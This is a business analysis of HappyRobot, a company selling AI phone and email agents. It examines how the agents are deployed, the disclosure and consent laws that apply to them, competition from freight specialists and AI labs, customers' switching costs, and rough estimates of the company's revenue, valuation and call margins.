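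According to one of HappyRobot's advertising pages, its engineers map a customer's processes, connect the agents to the customer's software, configure them and test them on real situations before the first agents go live. At an energy company, that might mean listening to calls about broken boilers to learn which faults callers can fix over the phone. The engineers would then need access to the technicians' calendar, a list of cases the agent must never handle, and an employee to check the agent's answers.

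HappyRobot already had a common platform in 2025, when Palafox told Upstarts Media that people still had to adjust the agents. Engineers made these adjustments at the end, essentially "vibe-coding" (having AI write software from plain-language descriptions) to fit the agents to each big customer. HappyRobot says this is because an agent's behaviour depends on the processes and incentives around it as well as on the model. The confusion between "B" and "8" at Encompass is a simple example, since nobody could have found all the troublesome part numbers without listening to Encompass's calls.

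Palafox also said that more than 95% of pilots turned into contracts. That rate is impressive, but nearly all the company's business was then in logistics. The rate could also reflect engineers adjusting each pilot until it worked, so it doesn't show that later pilots will need less effort.

HappyRobot says later deployments get faster because its engineers have seen more edge cases and connected more systems. It publishes no comparison between a customer's first and fifth agents, or between its first and fifth energy companies. On its advertising page, the company claims an average of under 30 days, which is near or below the low end of the 4 to 12 weeks that Dean gave. The page is aimed at freight companies, so both figures could be right if freight deployments have become quick and newer industries take longer. The 30-day figure may also be out of date, since the page still gives the company's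 funding as $62 million.

Calendar time is also a poor measure of learning. One engineer working for 12 weeks and two working for six put in the same amount of work, but the second deployment looks twice as fast. Salesforce sometimes sends a strategist and two engineers to one client for about three months to build agents for one or two uses, or around 39 person-weeks. HappyRobot would need to publish engineer-hours per agent for each industry to show that its deployments are getting easier.

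HappyRobot doesn't require its engineers to know a customer's industry in advance. Its job advertisement, *Forward Deployed Engineer*, accepts any level of experience, including new graduates. An insurer's first deployment will therefore depend heavily on how much time its claims staff can spare to teach the engineers.

### Which investors are customers

Orange, Deutsche Telekom, Bankinter and Tokio Marine have all invested in HappyRobot. Each would be a natural customer, but HappyRobot doesn't name any of them as one, and public accounts such as Telecompaper's *Orange and Deutsche Telekom participate in HappyRobot's funding round* describe only investments. Bankinter invested through its venture capital division, according to the bank's press release, which Vruno reprinted as *HappyRobot closes $150 million funding round with Bankinter participating*. The release presents the deal as part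 of the bank's programme of investing in innovative companies.

One of the two telecoms groups could be the unnamed company in the voice experiment, but nothing published connects them.

Choosing the agents for a bank's call centre is much better evidence that they work than a venture investment, because the head of the call centre needs software that won't give customers the wrong balance, while a venture team looks for companies whose shares might rise. The two decisions can be quite separate. Tokio Marine's fund backed HappyRobot in the same season that the insurer announced its work with OpenAI.

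Some investors use the product, but they are in transport. HappyRobot's customer list of May 2026 includes Ryder and the fleet-technology company Samsara, and the venture arms of both had invested by then. Their use supports the claim that the agents work in freight, which was already the best-supported part of HappyRobot's case.

A purchase by an existing shareholder would still be useful evidence, though weaker than a purchase by an unconnected customer. Suppose Orange invested $5 million and then signed a $1 million contract. HappyRobot could report $1 million of new telecoms revenue, but Orange would also gain from anything that raised the value of its stake in HappyRobot. A renewal at full price, approved by the department that uses the agents, would be more convincing.

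### When the caller is a consumer

A carrier's dispatcher may phone brokers dozens of times a week and knows what a reference number is. A gas customer may call once a year, without the bill to hand, possibly because the heating has failed. If the agent is useless, the dispatcher can call another broker, but the gas customer can't get another supplier to correct this month's bill. The law also gives consumers more protection than it gives businesses.

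Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, two days before HappyRobot announced the Series C. It requires providers to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know, by the start of the interaction, that they are dealing with an AI. The only exception relevant to ordinary business calls is when this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. HappyRobot works hard to make its agents sound human, so relying on that exception would be unwise.

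The duty protects truck drivers as well as consumers. It falls on the provider, normally the company that develops the system or puts it into service under its own name, so HappyRobot and its customers need to agree which of them is the provider. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. HappyRobot's claim of "alignment" with the Act is its own description of its design, not a certification.

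Some callers may hang up once they know they are talking to software. An agent's results may therefore look better in a country that doesn't require this disclosure than in Spain, which does.

Spain's customer-service law, Law 10/2025, came into force in late December 2025 and gave companies until late December 2026 to adapt. It covers energy and telecoms suppliers, among others. Companies can't make an automated system the only way to reach them, and callers can ask for a person. The law also sets a target of answering 95% of calls within three minutes and requires companies to resolve most complaints within 15 working days.

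An AI agent makes the answering target much easier to meet, but callers' right to speak to a person limits how many staff a company can cut. Suppose a company has made its staff hard to reach, and its agent takes 10,000 calls a day and passes 3,000 to them. If one in ten of the other 7,000 callers now asked for a person, staff would have 3,700 calls to answer, 23% more than before.

US law focuses on outgoing calls. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use an artificial or prerecorded voice, and in February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms regulator, ruled that this includes AI-generated voices. A company generally needs a person's prior consent to call their mobile phone with such a voice, and the FCC's rules require written consent for marketing. Since a Supreme Court decision in June 2025, trial courts can disagree with the FCC's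 reading of the Act, but relying on that would be risky. People can sue for $500 a call, or up to $1,500 if the breach was deliberate, so a campaign of 10,000 calls without consent could cost at least $5 million.

The mobile-phone rule covers drivers too, but a driver who gives a broker a number for updates about a load has usually consented to calls about that load, so HappyRobot's check calls carry fairly little risk. An energy company that phones a bought list of households takes a much greater risk. In the EU, automated marketing calls also need prior consent, which limits where a telecoms company could repeat the upgrade campaign.

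The AI Act classes software that screens job candidates as high-risk, so an AI agent that does this for a staffing firm needs human oversight and much more documentation than one that books a dock appointment.

### A disputed gas bill in Spain

HappyRobot lists billing disputes among the calls its agents can handle for utilities. For example, a customer in Seville might get a gas bill for €96 instead of the usual €48 (invented figures, excluding fixed charges and tax).

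The agent says it is an AI, confirms the customer's identity and looks up the bill, which charges for 120 cubic metres at €0.80 each. The bill is based on the last actual meter reading, 4,190, and an estimated new one, 4,310. The agent asks the customer to read the meter, and the customer reports 4,250. The customer has therefore used 60 cubic metres and should pay €48.

Code can check that the new reading isn't lower than the last one. If the transcriber heard 4,150, the code would reject it. But if the transcriber heard 4,280, the reading would look reasonable and the corrected bill would be €72. Repeating the digits to the customer would help, and a photograph of the meter sent by WhatsApp would be better.

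Even with the correct meter reading, the agent may not be able to correct the bill. In Spain, the company that sells the gas is separate from the distributor that runs the pipes and reads the meters. Nedgia, a distributor whose customer-service agents IBM built, serves 70% of the country's gas consumers, so a supplier selling nationwide also has to deal with other distributors. HappyRobot would need a connection to each distributor, or an employee would have to forward the reading.

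While the supplier waits, code should suspend payment reminders for the disputed amount. Otherwise one agent could apologise for the bill and another could demand payment two days later. If the customer asks for a person at any point, the agent has to transfer the call along with the reading and the history.

A customer may say they never signed up, as happened at Naturgy. A case file from the AEPD, Spain's data protection agency, describes somebody who received Naturgy bills in July and August 2022 and asked for a recording of the call in which the contract was made. Naturgy sent it 12 days later. A company called Yellow Thinks admitted to Naturgy that one of its sales agents had used a colleague's login to process the contract. The person later got their money back.

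An AI agent that checked only the customer database would have found a contract and an unpaid bill, and might have offered to spread the cost over three months. It would have needed to recognise a different kind of dispute, stop asking for money and pass the case to somebody who could listen to the recording and cancel the contract. That person would still have found the wrong salesperson's name in the system.

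HappyRobot could use its existing phone and workflow software for both calls, but it would have to build the meter check, the distributor connections and the procedure for disputed contracts. Some of that work should carry over to a second Spanish gas supplier, which would use the same meters and distributors and follow the same law, but almost none of it would carry over to a British insurer.

### Developments since August

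HappyRobot has recently hired people who know how to sell to large companies. On 10 September it named Alberto Granados, a former president of Microsoft Spain, as non-executive chairman of growth and expansion, according to Europa Press' *Alberto Granados impulsará el crecimiento y la expansión global de HappyRobot* (2026). El Español's *Alberto Granados* (2026) puts his time at Microsoft at more than 30 years. Mia Bjorkenstam, who joined before the round to run Europe, the Middle East and Africa, came from Palantir, where she started as a deployment strategist, according to Ybáñez's *Welcoming Mia Bjorkenstam, Managing Director, EMEA to HappyRobot*.

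Granados could well get HappyRobot meetings with Spanish banks and insurers that a young freight-software company would struggle to arrange, but the agents would still have to work after the sale.

The company has also opened in Argentina, though there it is relying on logistics, the industry it already knows. Dergarabedian's *HappyRobot desembarca en la Argentina para acelerar la automatización de empresas* (2026) describes the promised benefits for foreign-trade logistics and supply chains. Inversor Latam's *El nuevo unicornio de IA aterriza en el país* (2026) reports that the agents resolve more than 75% of phone enquiries on their own. The August announcement gave a figure of 70%, but that was an average for customer care, so the agents may not have improved.

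Two new products, Prisma and Surface, could matter more for the move into other industries. HappyRobot presents Prisma as a way for customers to plan according to their business goals instead of building each workflow themselves. Surface is a screen recorder that Europa Press covered on 3 December. If it works well, an engineer new to insurance could study 20 recorded claims before meeting the claims team, which would then have less to explain.

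Surface will be harder to use in consumer businesses than in freight. An employee can agree to have their screen recorded, but the policyholder whose medical claim appears on it hasn't agreed. European data protection law would require the insurer to justify recording that information or leave it out. Regulators also doubt that employees can freely refuse such a request from their employer. A freight broker's screen shows mostly loads, prices and company names, so Surface may be easiest to sell in freight, where HappyRobot needs the least help.

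## Competition from rivals, customers' own systems and AI laboratories

Most of HappyRobot's published customer stories come from freight, where it competes with Augment, another San Francisco company that sells AI agents to freight brokers and trucking companies. Augment announced a $100 million Series B on 1 December 2026, bringing its total funding to $210 million, compared with HappyRobot's $211.5 million.

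### Augment and the other freight specialists

Augment's agent, Augie, makes calls, writes emails and uses carriers' websites and customers' software. It prepares quotes, books loads, tracks shipments and handles bills, according to *Augment raises $100 million to expand AI agents across freight and distribution* (Hatzis, 2026). These tasks closely match HappyRobot's list of freight jobs. Augment's customers include the trucking companies Werner and Schneider and the brokers Echo and Arrive.

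Augment had been operating publicly for only five months when it announced its Series A in September 2025. HappyRobot had signed its first freight customer more than a year before Augment appeared, but that head start didn't stop Augment from winning large customers.

Augment's figures, like HappyRobot's, are hard to interpret. Augment says its revenue has grown 20-fold since the start of 2026 but doesn't give the starting point, so revenue could have risen from $500,000 to $10 million or from $5 million to $100 million. It also says its logistics customers manage $100 billion of freight, up from $35 billion in September 2025. That total could include all the freight of a broker that uses Augie only to answer one inbox. Augment's chief executive, Harish Abbott, declined to tell Hatzis how many customers have Augie in live use.

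Augment says it calculates the hours it saves by comparing the time Augie spends on each task with an estimate of how long a person would have taken. By this measure, it expects to save customers more than 1.5 million hours in 2026, or about 125,000 a month on average. HappyRobot reports saving 28,000 hours a month at a single customer, so the two companies could be working on a similar scale.

Abbott also told Hatzis that some customers had gone from three or four uses of Augie to 16 within a month or two. HappyRobot argues that an agent already at work in a business makes the next one easier to add. Abbott's account is the best public example of this, but it comes from a competitor. If the effect is real, it protects whichever supplier a customer chose first, so HappyRobot and Augment would each find it hard to win the other's customers.

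Augment has gone further into wholesale distribution than HappyRobot, with customers including the roofing supplier ABC Supply and the air-conditioning distributor Watsco. Abbott also co-founded Deliverr, which stored and shipped goods for online shops and was bought by Shopify for $2.1 billion in 2022. HappyRobot has an energy company using its product in live operations, a larger presence in Europe and Latin America, and phone technology that it partly built itself. Augment plans to use its new funding to get customers started in days and let them build more of their own workflows. If that works, freight customers could come to see HappyRobot's deployment engineers as an avoidable expense.

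The smaller specialists compete on narrower offers. Sacra describes three of them:

| Company | What it sells | How it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Pallet | Paperwork and quoting for logistics firms | Charges per task and offers 60-day risk-free pilots |
| FleetWorks | Agents that answer every incoming carrier call | Aims at smaller brokers that need cover day and night |
| CloneOps | Agents for phone, email and text | Checks callers' voices for fraud and connects directly to Transport Pro, a transport management system |

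Pallet's terms are the most awkward for HappyRobot because a broker can try Pallet for quotes for two months, keep HappyRobot for phone calls and compare the bills. FleetWorks is less of a threat while HappyRobot sells mainly to large companies, but it could make it harder for HappyRobot to start selling to small brokers.

Companies that already supply a broker's software have a different advantage. Alvys (2026), which sells a transport management system, introduced agents in August that customers can adapt. These agents run inside the system, so they can use the broker's load records without a separate connection. HappyRobot says it works with eight such systems and can link them to the phone, email and accounts. That should matter more to a large company running several systems than to a small broker running only Alvys. Sacra names project44, which sells shipment-tracking software, as another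 firm that can add agents to a product its customers already pay for.

Investors have also funded companies whose work is closer to the planning and spending decisions at the top of HappyRobot's pyramid than to check calls. *Freehand raises $75M to put AI agents in charge of supply-chain spend* (Dina, 2026) reports on a start-up whose agents manage supply-chain spending for very large companies. PYMNTS's *Auger Raises $50 Million to Build Autonomous Supply Chain Operating System* (2026) covers another July funding round. HappyRobot expects to start with the calls and move up to planning and spending decisions, but Freehand or Auger may already be handling those by then.

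In September, Loadsmart launched agents that work inside the systems large shippers already use, supported by its own freight staff (Loadsmart, 2026). When an agent can't resolve a problem, Loadsmart could in principle hand the load to those staff, while HappyRobot has to pass the problem back to the customer.

### C.H. Robinson's own agents

The largest logistics companies may not need a supplier. C.H. Robinson, one of the biggest American freight brokers, handles 37 million shipments a year for 75,000 customers. It builds its own agents, though it buys some of the underlying technology. According to a Microsoft customer story, the company used large language models to develop its own software for answering customers' emails.

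C.H. Robinson's agents now handle most stages of a shipment, including pricing, orders, dock appointments, tracking and invoices. In March, C.H. Robinson (2026) reported that the agents return a price in 32 seconds, process an order in 90 seconds and book appointments at 42,000 locations. Transport Topics' *C.H. Robinson Expands AI Agents Across Shipment Life Cycle* reported that they had performed more than 3 million tasks by spring 2025, including over a million quotes and a million orders. Dave Bozeman, the chief executive, said in McKinsey's *Discipline meets disruption* that the order agent alone saves 600 hours a day. Over 21 working days that comes to 12,600 hours, a little under half of what HappyRobot reports for its busiest known customer.

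In October, C.H. Robinson extended its AI agents to ocean freight, air freight and customs work. A quote could previously take three days for an ocean shipment and a full day for air cargo. According to ITLN's *C.H. Robinson deploys AI agents to accelerate global freight routing* (2026), both now take two to three minutes, and the agents have produced more than 80,000 quotes for over 3,600 customers.

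Evidence that the agents improve the service is weaker. C.H. Robinson compared truckload shipments from January 2024 to January 2026 and found that those whose orders and appointments its agents handled started moving 11% faster on average and had 7% better on-time pickup. Another C.H. Robinson release gives only the best cases, 23% and 35%. The company fairly calls these statistically significant relationships, but it doesn't say it assigned shipments to the agents at random. If the agents got the tidy orders bound for warehouses with online booking, and staff got the rest, the agents' shipments would have gone better anyway.

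Automation's effect on staff is clearer at C.H. Robinson than at any of HappyRobot's customers. Trucking Dive reports that the company's average headcount fell from just over 14,500 to just under 13,000 in the year to the third quarter of 2025, and attributes the reduction to automated tasks. In *C.H. Robinson’s CEO is running his AI transformation on Lean principles* (Brady, 2026), Bozeman says that hundreds of people used to track loads, schedule appointments and respond to requests for quotes. Agents now do that work, and Bozeman doesn't expect to refill those jobs.

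C.H. Robinson's profits have grown too. In its second-quarter statement, C.H. Robinson (2026) reported productivity more than 60% higher than at the end of 2022 and an operating margin of 40.9% in its North American trucking business, up 2.8 percentage points in a year. Yet StockStory's *C.H. Robinson Worldwide (NASDAQ:CHRW) reports upbeat Q3 2026* (2026) gives an operating margin of only 5.1% for the whole company.

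The two figures differ mainly because they divide profit by different things. Suppose a broker charges a shipper $1,000, pays the carrier $900 and spends $59 of the remaining $100 on its own costs. Its $41 profit is 41% of what it keeps after paying the carrier, but 4.1% of what it charges. C.H. Robinson divides profit by what it keeps, which is better for judging office automation because agents can reduce the $59 but not the $900.

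C.H. Robinson's third-quarter revenue rose 29.5% to $5.36 billion, and its profit was $198.5 million, according to dpa-AFX's *C.H. Robinson Worldwide Inc. Reveals Advance In Q3 Income* (2026). The 5.1% margin was the same as a year earlier. That may understate how well the company did, because it had already reported sharply rising truck prices in the second quarter. If the price of the $1,000 load rose to $1,300 and the broker still kept $100, its revenue would rise 30% with no extra profit, and its margin would shrink. It is hard to tell how much AI helped keep the margin steady, since the company also redesigned its processes to remove wasted steps.

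C.H. Robinson explains its lead with an argument much like HappyRobot's. Its chief technology officer, Mike Neill, says AI can't reason accurately about a customer's supply chain without large amounts of real shipping data, and the company claims to have more than 100 trillion data points. But C.H. Robinson already owned that data as a broker. If Neill is right, the valuable knowledge in freight belongs to freight companies, and a supplier such as HappyRobot can use it only as long as they allow.

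Most brokers still can't build their own agents as C.H. Robinson has, because they handle too few shipments to spread the cost over. If a team of 20 engineers costs $4 million a year, that is about 11 cents per shipment for a company with 37 million shipments, but $20 for a broker with 200,000, out of the $100 or so it keeps on each. HappyRobot can spread the cost of its engineers across more than 150 customers. Size alone doesn't determine whether a company builds its own agents, since DHL is big enough to build them and chose to buy them.

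Rival brokers will not want to run their calls through C.H. Robinson, but the company affects HappyRobot indirectly by taking loads from brokers that HappyRobot serves. C.H. Robinson's North American shipments have grown faster than the Cass index, a standard measure of freight volumes, for 13 quarters in a row. A broker losing business to C.H. Robinson might well buy HappyRobot's agents to catch up, but if that failed, it would have fewer loads for them to work on.

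### Customer-service agents outside freight

HappyRobot is often the newcomer in energy, telecoms and insurance. Sierra, Decagon and Parloa sell agents that answer customers' questions and carry out requests such as changing a booking. Investors valued Sierra at $10 billion in September 2025, and Decagon at $4.5 billion and Parloa at $3 billion in January 2026. These valuations are old for this market, but even the lowest was more than twice HappyRobot's current $1.2 billion.

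Parloa, based in Berlin, is probably HappyRobot's most direct threat in Europe. It started with phone calls to large call centres, and its customers include the insurer Allianz. Parloa could therefore offer other insurers a reference from their own industry, while HappyRobot would have to offer one from a gas company or a freight broker.

Sierra usually charges for results, such as a resolved enquiry, so a customer pays less if the agent fails. This appeals to companies that doubt their suppliers' figures, although it makes the definition of "resolved" even more important. Decagon lets a customer's staff write an agent's procedures in ordinary language and use code to control the steps that must not vary. Salesforce's Agent Script does something similar, so buyers can get HappyRobot's sensible mixture of model and code elsewhere.

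Salesforce's main advantage is that many large companies already keep their customer records in its software. Its agent can open those records without a new connection, and the companies' security teams have already approved Salesforce as a supplier. HappyRobot is more useful when the work involves several systems that Salesforce doesn't control. In the Seville gas dispute, for example, the account might be in Salesforce, the bill in another program and the meter reading with the distributor.

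HappyRobot's freight experience could help in the same dispute. A good customer-service agent could take the new meter reading and apologise for the bill, but someone would still have to chase the distributor, check that it had accepted the reading and call the customer back. Freight brokers spend their days chasing outside companies in this way, and HappyRobot has built much of its product around that work. Sierra, Decagon and Parloa mostly began by handling calls from customers.

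That advantage may not last, because customer-service firms could add outgoing calls to suppliers. HappyRobot also needs someone at the energy company to buy the whole process, but the head of the call centre may want only shorter queues, and chasing suppliers may be the job of another department with its own budget.

Sacra considers ElevenLabs, which sells synthetic voices and tools for building voice agents, a weaker rival because it lacks freight connections and expertise. That gap matters less outside freight, because HappyRobot has published few ready-made connections there either.

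### OpenAI and the other laboratories

HappyRobot's customers can choose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all of which also sell tools for building agents. OpenAI's Frontier, introduced in February 2026, competes most directly with HappyRobot and is much like the product HappyRobot describes in its essay. Large companies use Frontier to build, run and supervise agents. It connects a company's databases and applications so that the agents share the same business context, and OpenAI sends engineers to help install the agents.

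OpenAI named Uber and the insurer State Farm among Frontier's first users. Uber is also on HappyRobot's customer list. The two products may serve different parts of Uber, and there is no sign that one has replaced the other.

A laboratory that competes with its own customers pays only what its models cost to run, can train them for the jobs that sell best, and may be able to use a new model before anyone else. Its price advantage could be modest, though. Suppose HappyRobot charges $1 for a call and pays a laboratory 20 cents for the model, of which 10 cents is the laboratory's profit. If the laboratory sold the call directly and gave up only that profit, it could charge 90 cents. It would still need phone lines, connections, tests and engineers, which account for most of the other 80 cents.

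Tests of voice agents support both sides. The software around the model made a large difference in Meyer and colleagues' electricity calls, but most of the recent gain on Sierra's test came from a single new model. If models take over more of the listening, speaking and checking, HappyRobot's phone engineering will be worth less. HappyRobot seems to expect some of this, since it is working towards a single speech-to-speech model.

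Laboratories can also withdraw access to a model. In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of the coding company Windsurf's direct access to Claude with a few days' notice, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf. HappyRobot is less exposed because it can send work to several suppliers. Customers would still notice a sudden switch, because an agent tuned and tested on one model may behave differently on another, and HappyRobot would have to rerun the tests.

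For now, OpenAI is most likely to win customers that have strong engineers and want a general platform. A freight broker that wants its check calls handled next month has more reason to choose HappyRobot. But large companies often have strong engineers, and HappyRobot is trying to sell them a system for the whole business, which puts it in direct competition with OpenAI's Frontier.

### What a customer would have to move

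HappyRobot's main defence is that its agents accumulate knowledge a new supplier would lack. How well this protects HappyRobot depends on what customers can take with them when they leave. The table shows what they can usually take, though a contract can change any of it.

| Item | Who normally controls it | What changing supplier involves |
|---|---|---|
| Phone numbers | The customer | Sending the calls to another supplier |
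| Loads, bills and customer records | The customer | Giving the new supplier access |
| Connections to the customer's software | HappyRobot controls its code, the customer controls access | Rebuilding them or using the new supplier's own |
| Prompts and workflows | Depends on the contract | Copying the text and rebuilding the steps |
| Northstars and test cases | Depends on the contract | Copying them and testing the new agent |
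| Recordings and transcripts | Usually the customer, though HappyRobot stores them | Exporting them |
| The agents' memory of past work | Depends on the contract | Converting it to another format, if HappyRobot will export it |

The phone line is the easiest part to move to a rival, because drivers would keep calling the same number. A broker could test Augment by sending it one call in ten for a month and comparing the bookings.

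A customer will find it much easier to leave HappyRobot if it keeps its own copy of its test cases, which may be more valuable than its prompts. A prompt written for HappyRobot's system may need changes to work on another, but a list of 500 difficult calls with the right outcome for each would let a customer test any supplier. Encompass, for instance, could check whether another agent confuses "B" with "8" before sending it real callers.

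Sacra says HappyRobot's on-site engineers make it harder for customers to switch because the engineers have learned how each customer works. A competitor could match this by sending its own engineers, but the customer's employees would have to explain their work again, which they may mind more than the price of switching.

How soon a customer recovers the cost of switching depends heavily on how long the move takes. Suppose a customer pays HappyRobot $400,000 a year and a competitor offers the same work for $300,000. If moving costs $150,000 in engineers' and employees' time, the customer needs 18 months to recover it and will probably stay. If the new supplier's software can learn most of the job from exported calls, and moving costs only $50,000, the customer recovers it in six months. The customer could also use the offer to get a discount from HappyRobot and stay, which would reduce HappyRobot's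 revenue without showing up as a lost customer.

There is little public evidence of customers switching suppliers. HappyRobot benefited from at least one switch, when its agent took over carrier screening at U.S. Xpress, which had used another supplier's phone-number check. Naturgy works with several suppliers across its group, and Uber appears on two customer lists. No customer seems to have announced leaving HappyRobot for a competitor, but companies seldom announce such things.

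Many of HappyRobot's customers are also too new to have had the choice. Its number of enterprise customers roughly doubled between its last two rounds, so about half had been with it for less than a year when it announced the Series C. If they signed annual contracts, they would not yet have faced a first renewal. Most will have done so by August 2027, and Augment has a new $100 million it can use to compete for the freight companies among them.

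## Whether the business supports a $1.2 billion valuation

HappyRobot does not publish its revenue or profit. Pablo Palafox has given reporters growth rates and one vague revenue figure. These are enough to roughly estimate the ratio of the company's valuation to its revenue, but not how much of that revenue it keeps as profit.

### What the $1.2 billion measures

The Series C investors own 12.5% of HappyRobot ($150 million ÷ $1.2 billion). The value of $1.05 billion before the investment assumes that all their shares were new and the whole $150 million went to the company. If founders or employees had sold $30 million of their own shares in the round, HappyRobot would have received $120 million, and the value before the investment would be $1.08 billion. The company hasn't mentioned any such sales.

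The $1.2 billion valuation is the price of the newest shares multiplied by the total number of shares, not an amount anyone paid for HappyRobot. The older shares probably carry weaker rights. The Series A and Series B investors bought preferred stock. WilmerHale's notice about the Series C doesn't give the type of share, but investors in a round this large rarely accept anything other than preferred stock.

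A liquidation preference is the right to be repaid first in a sale. Under the standard version, holders of preferred stock can take either their original investment or their percentage of the sale price. If another company bought HappyRobot for $800 million, the Series C investors' 12.5% would be worth $100 million, so they would take back their $150 million instead. The other shareholders would divide the remaining $650 million. Each 1% of the company would bring a Series C investor $12 million and a founder about $7.4 million, although the $1.2 billion valuation is calculated as if all shares were worth the same.

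HappyRobot probably agreed to something like this standard version. Cooley's *Q3 2026 Venture Financing Report* (2026) covers 162 deals the law firm handled in the quarter HappyRobot raised its round. In 97.5% of them, the preference equaled the original investment, and in 98.1%, investors had to choose between their money back and a share of the proceeds. Investors with "participating" stock get both, which would give them about $231 million in the $800 million sale. Fenwick (2026), another law firm, also found such terms rare.

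Preferences can make a headline valuation misleading. In *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality*, Gornall and Strebulaev (2020) used legal filings to value each class of share at 135 American companies with reported valuations above $1 billion, and found that the reported figures were on average 48% too high. The same correction would reduce HappyRobot's valuation to about $810 million.

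That is probably too harsh. In an earlier version of the paper, Gornall and Strebulaev found that 14% of the companies had guaranteed recent investors a return if the company went public, and 32% had agreed to repay those investors before all others. If HappyRobot gave only the standard preference, the correction should be smaller. The preference also matters less the better the company does. In any sale above $1.2 billion, the Series C investors would get more by taking their 12.5% share of the proceeds, like everyone else, than by using the preference.

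### How much revenue HappyRobot has

The new valuation is 2.4 times the roughly $500 million reported for the Series B. Palafox told Lazarus that revenue grew more than fivefold in the eleven months between the two rounds, so the new investors paid about half as much for each dollar of revenue as Base10 did (2.4 ÷ 5 = 0.48). The new valuation includes the new investors' $150 million in cash. Without that cash, the valuation rose from roughly $500 million to $1.05 billion, so Base10's shares are worth about 2.1 times as much as before, or less if HappyRobot issued shares to employees between the rounds.

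The lower price per dollar of revenue isn't a bad sign, because Base10 was paying for growth that hadn't happened yet, and much of it then happened. Quili Peña, HappyRobot's head of strategy and operations, similarly called the earlier rounds "more of a bet on the future" in FreightWaves' *HappyRobot Series C mints FreightTech’s newest unicorn*.

Palafox told Upstarts Media in September 2025 that revenue was "well into" eight figures, or more than $10 million. The table multiplies three possible starting revenues by five and divides each valuation by the result.

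| Annual revenue in September 2025 | Annual revenue in August 2026 | Series B valuation ÷ revenue | Series C valuation ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $50 million | 50 | 24 |
| $20 million | $100 million | 25 | 12 |
| $30 million | $150 million | 17 | 8 |

If Palafox's statements are accurate, revenue is above $50 million and the Series C multiple is below 24. "Well into" suggests a figure comfortably above $10 million, so the multiple could be much lower.

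Palafox's other figures support the second row. Annual recurring revenue was $2.2 million at the time of the podcast, recorded around the Series A, and Palafox said revenue grew more than tenfold between the Series A and the Series B. Annual recurring revenue would then be more than $22 million in September 2025 and more than $110 million in August 2026, for a multiple below 11. But revenue was growing so fast that this estimate could be far off if the podcast was recorded a few months before or after the Series A.

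HappyRobot's job advertisement for a deployment engineer is also some evidence for a lower figure. It mentions the Series B but still describes the company as "on track for double-digit ARR", presumably meaning annual recurring revenue of at least $10 million. The company may have forgotten to update the line. If the line was still true, and revenue at the Series B was $8 million, revenue would now be $40 million and the valuation would be 30 times that.

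The number of tasks the agents handle makes annual revenue of either $50 million or $100 million believable, though it can't confirm either figure. HappyRobot reports more than 15 million interactions a month, or 180 million a year. Revenue of $50 million would be about 28 cents per interaction, and $100 million would be about 56 cents. HappyRobot has advertised a pay-as-you-go price of 25 cents a minute to developers, so a two-minute call costs 50 cents. Large customers negotiate their own prices and probably pay less, and many of the interactions are emails or text messages.

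An audited figure could change the multiple substantially, partly because start-ups usually quote revenue at the current annualized rate. If HappyRobot's annualized revenue rose steadily from $10 million to $50 million over eleven months, it would have earned only about $24 million in the year to August 2026. Its valuation would be 24 times the current rate but about 50 times the year's revenue. Both multiples would be correct, but the first is more informative for a company growing this fast, provided customers stay.

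An audit would also separate subscription revenue from one-off fees for installing agents. If one-off fees made up a fifth of the $50 million, recurring revenue would be $40 million, and the $1.2 billion valuation would be 30 times that.

### How much comes from existing customers

Palafox also told Lazarus that net dollar retention had passed 150%. Net dollar retention is what a group of customers pays now divided by what the same group paid a year earlier. At that rate, customers who together spent $100 with HappyRobot last year now spend more than $150, even though the group includes those who have left.

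HappyRobot had about 70 enterprise customers at the Series B and has about 150 now, so roughly 80 are new. If total revenue has grown fivefold since then, older customers supply 1.5 times the company's revenue at the Series B, and new ones supply 3.5 times. The average new customer therefore pays about twice as much as the average older one. If revenue was $10 million at the Series B, older customers now pay an average of about $214,000 a year ($15 million ÷ 70) and new ones about $438,000 ($35 million ÷ 80).

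This calculation assumes that no customers left, that the retention figure covers the same eleven months as the growth figure, and that enterprise customers bring in all the revenue. If 10 of the original 70 had left, there would be 90 new customers and 60 older ones, and the new ones would pay about 1.6 times as much. Either way, HappyRobot seems to be winning bigger contracts than before, which makes its deployment engineers easier to pay for.

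About 70% of revenue at the Series C (3.5 ÷ 5) came from the newer customers, few of which are likely to have faced a renewal by then.

A retention rate of 150% can also depend on very few customers. Palafox said that one large American supply-chain company increased its contract tenfold in a year. If that company had accounted for 5.6% of revenue at the start, its increase would have raised net dollar retention to 150% even if every other customer's spending had stayed the same. Palafox said others increased their commitments by up to five times, so the growth didn't all come from one customer. But the median customer's spending may have risen much less than 50%.

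Net dollar retention can also hide departures. If customers responsible for 20% of revenue left and the rest increased their spending by 87.5%, net dollar retention would still be 150%. Gross retention, which excludes increases, would be 80%, so a prospective investor should ask for both.

Some of the spending also comes from a sister company of one shareholder, Wave-X, the venture arm of Austria's WALTER GROUP. The group owns the trucking company LKW WALTER and uses HappyRobot's agents for between five and ten tasks, including dispatching and collecting payments. Thomas Muscher, who runs Wave-X, told FreightWaves that once it has invested, "we are actually fighting for the startup to get the contract". The group seems to use the agents seriously, and the business is legitimate, but HappyRobot had help winning it that it won't have at most companies.

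### What the calls cost to run

HappyRobot hasn't published its gross margin. A phone agent's direct costs include transcription, the language model, the synthetic voice and the phone line. In *Vapi AI Pricing*, Ybáñez (2026) cites a third party's tests of Vapi, a platform developers use to assemble their own voice agents. In those tests, transcription cost 0.8 to 1.7 cents a minute, the language model from under a cent to 32 cents, and the voice from under a cent to 65 cents.

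The table compares two possible set-ups with HappyRobot's advertised price of 25 cents a minute. The model and voice costs are examples from within Ybáñez's ranges, and the phone-line cost is an assumption.

| Cents per minute | Cheap set-up | Expensive set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| Language model | 0.5 | 8.0 |
| Synthetic voice | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| Phone line | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Total cost | 2.8 | 15.7 |
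| Left from 25 cents | 22.2 (89%) | 9.3 (37%) |

An 89% margin would be good for a strong software company, while 37% is closer to that of a services business. With the most expensive model and voice in Ybáñez's ranges, the call would cost HappyRobot nearly four times what it charges. Using cheap models for simple steps therefore affects HappyRobot's profit as well as its customers' bills.

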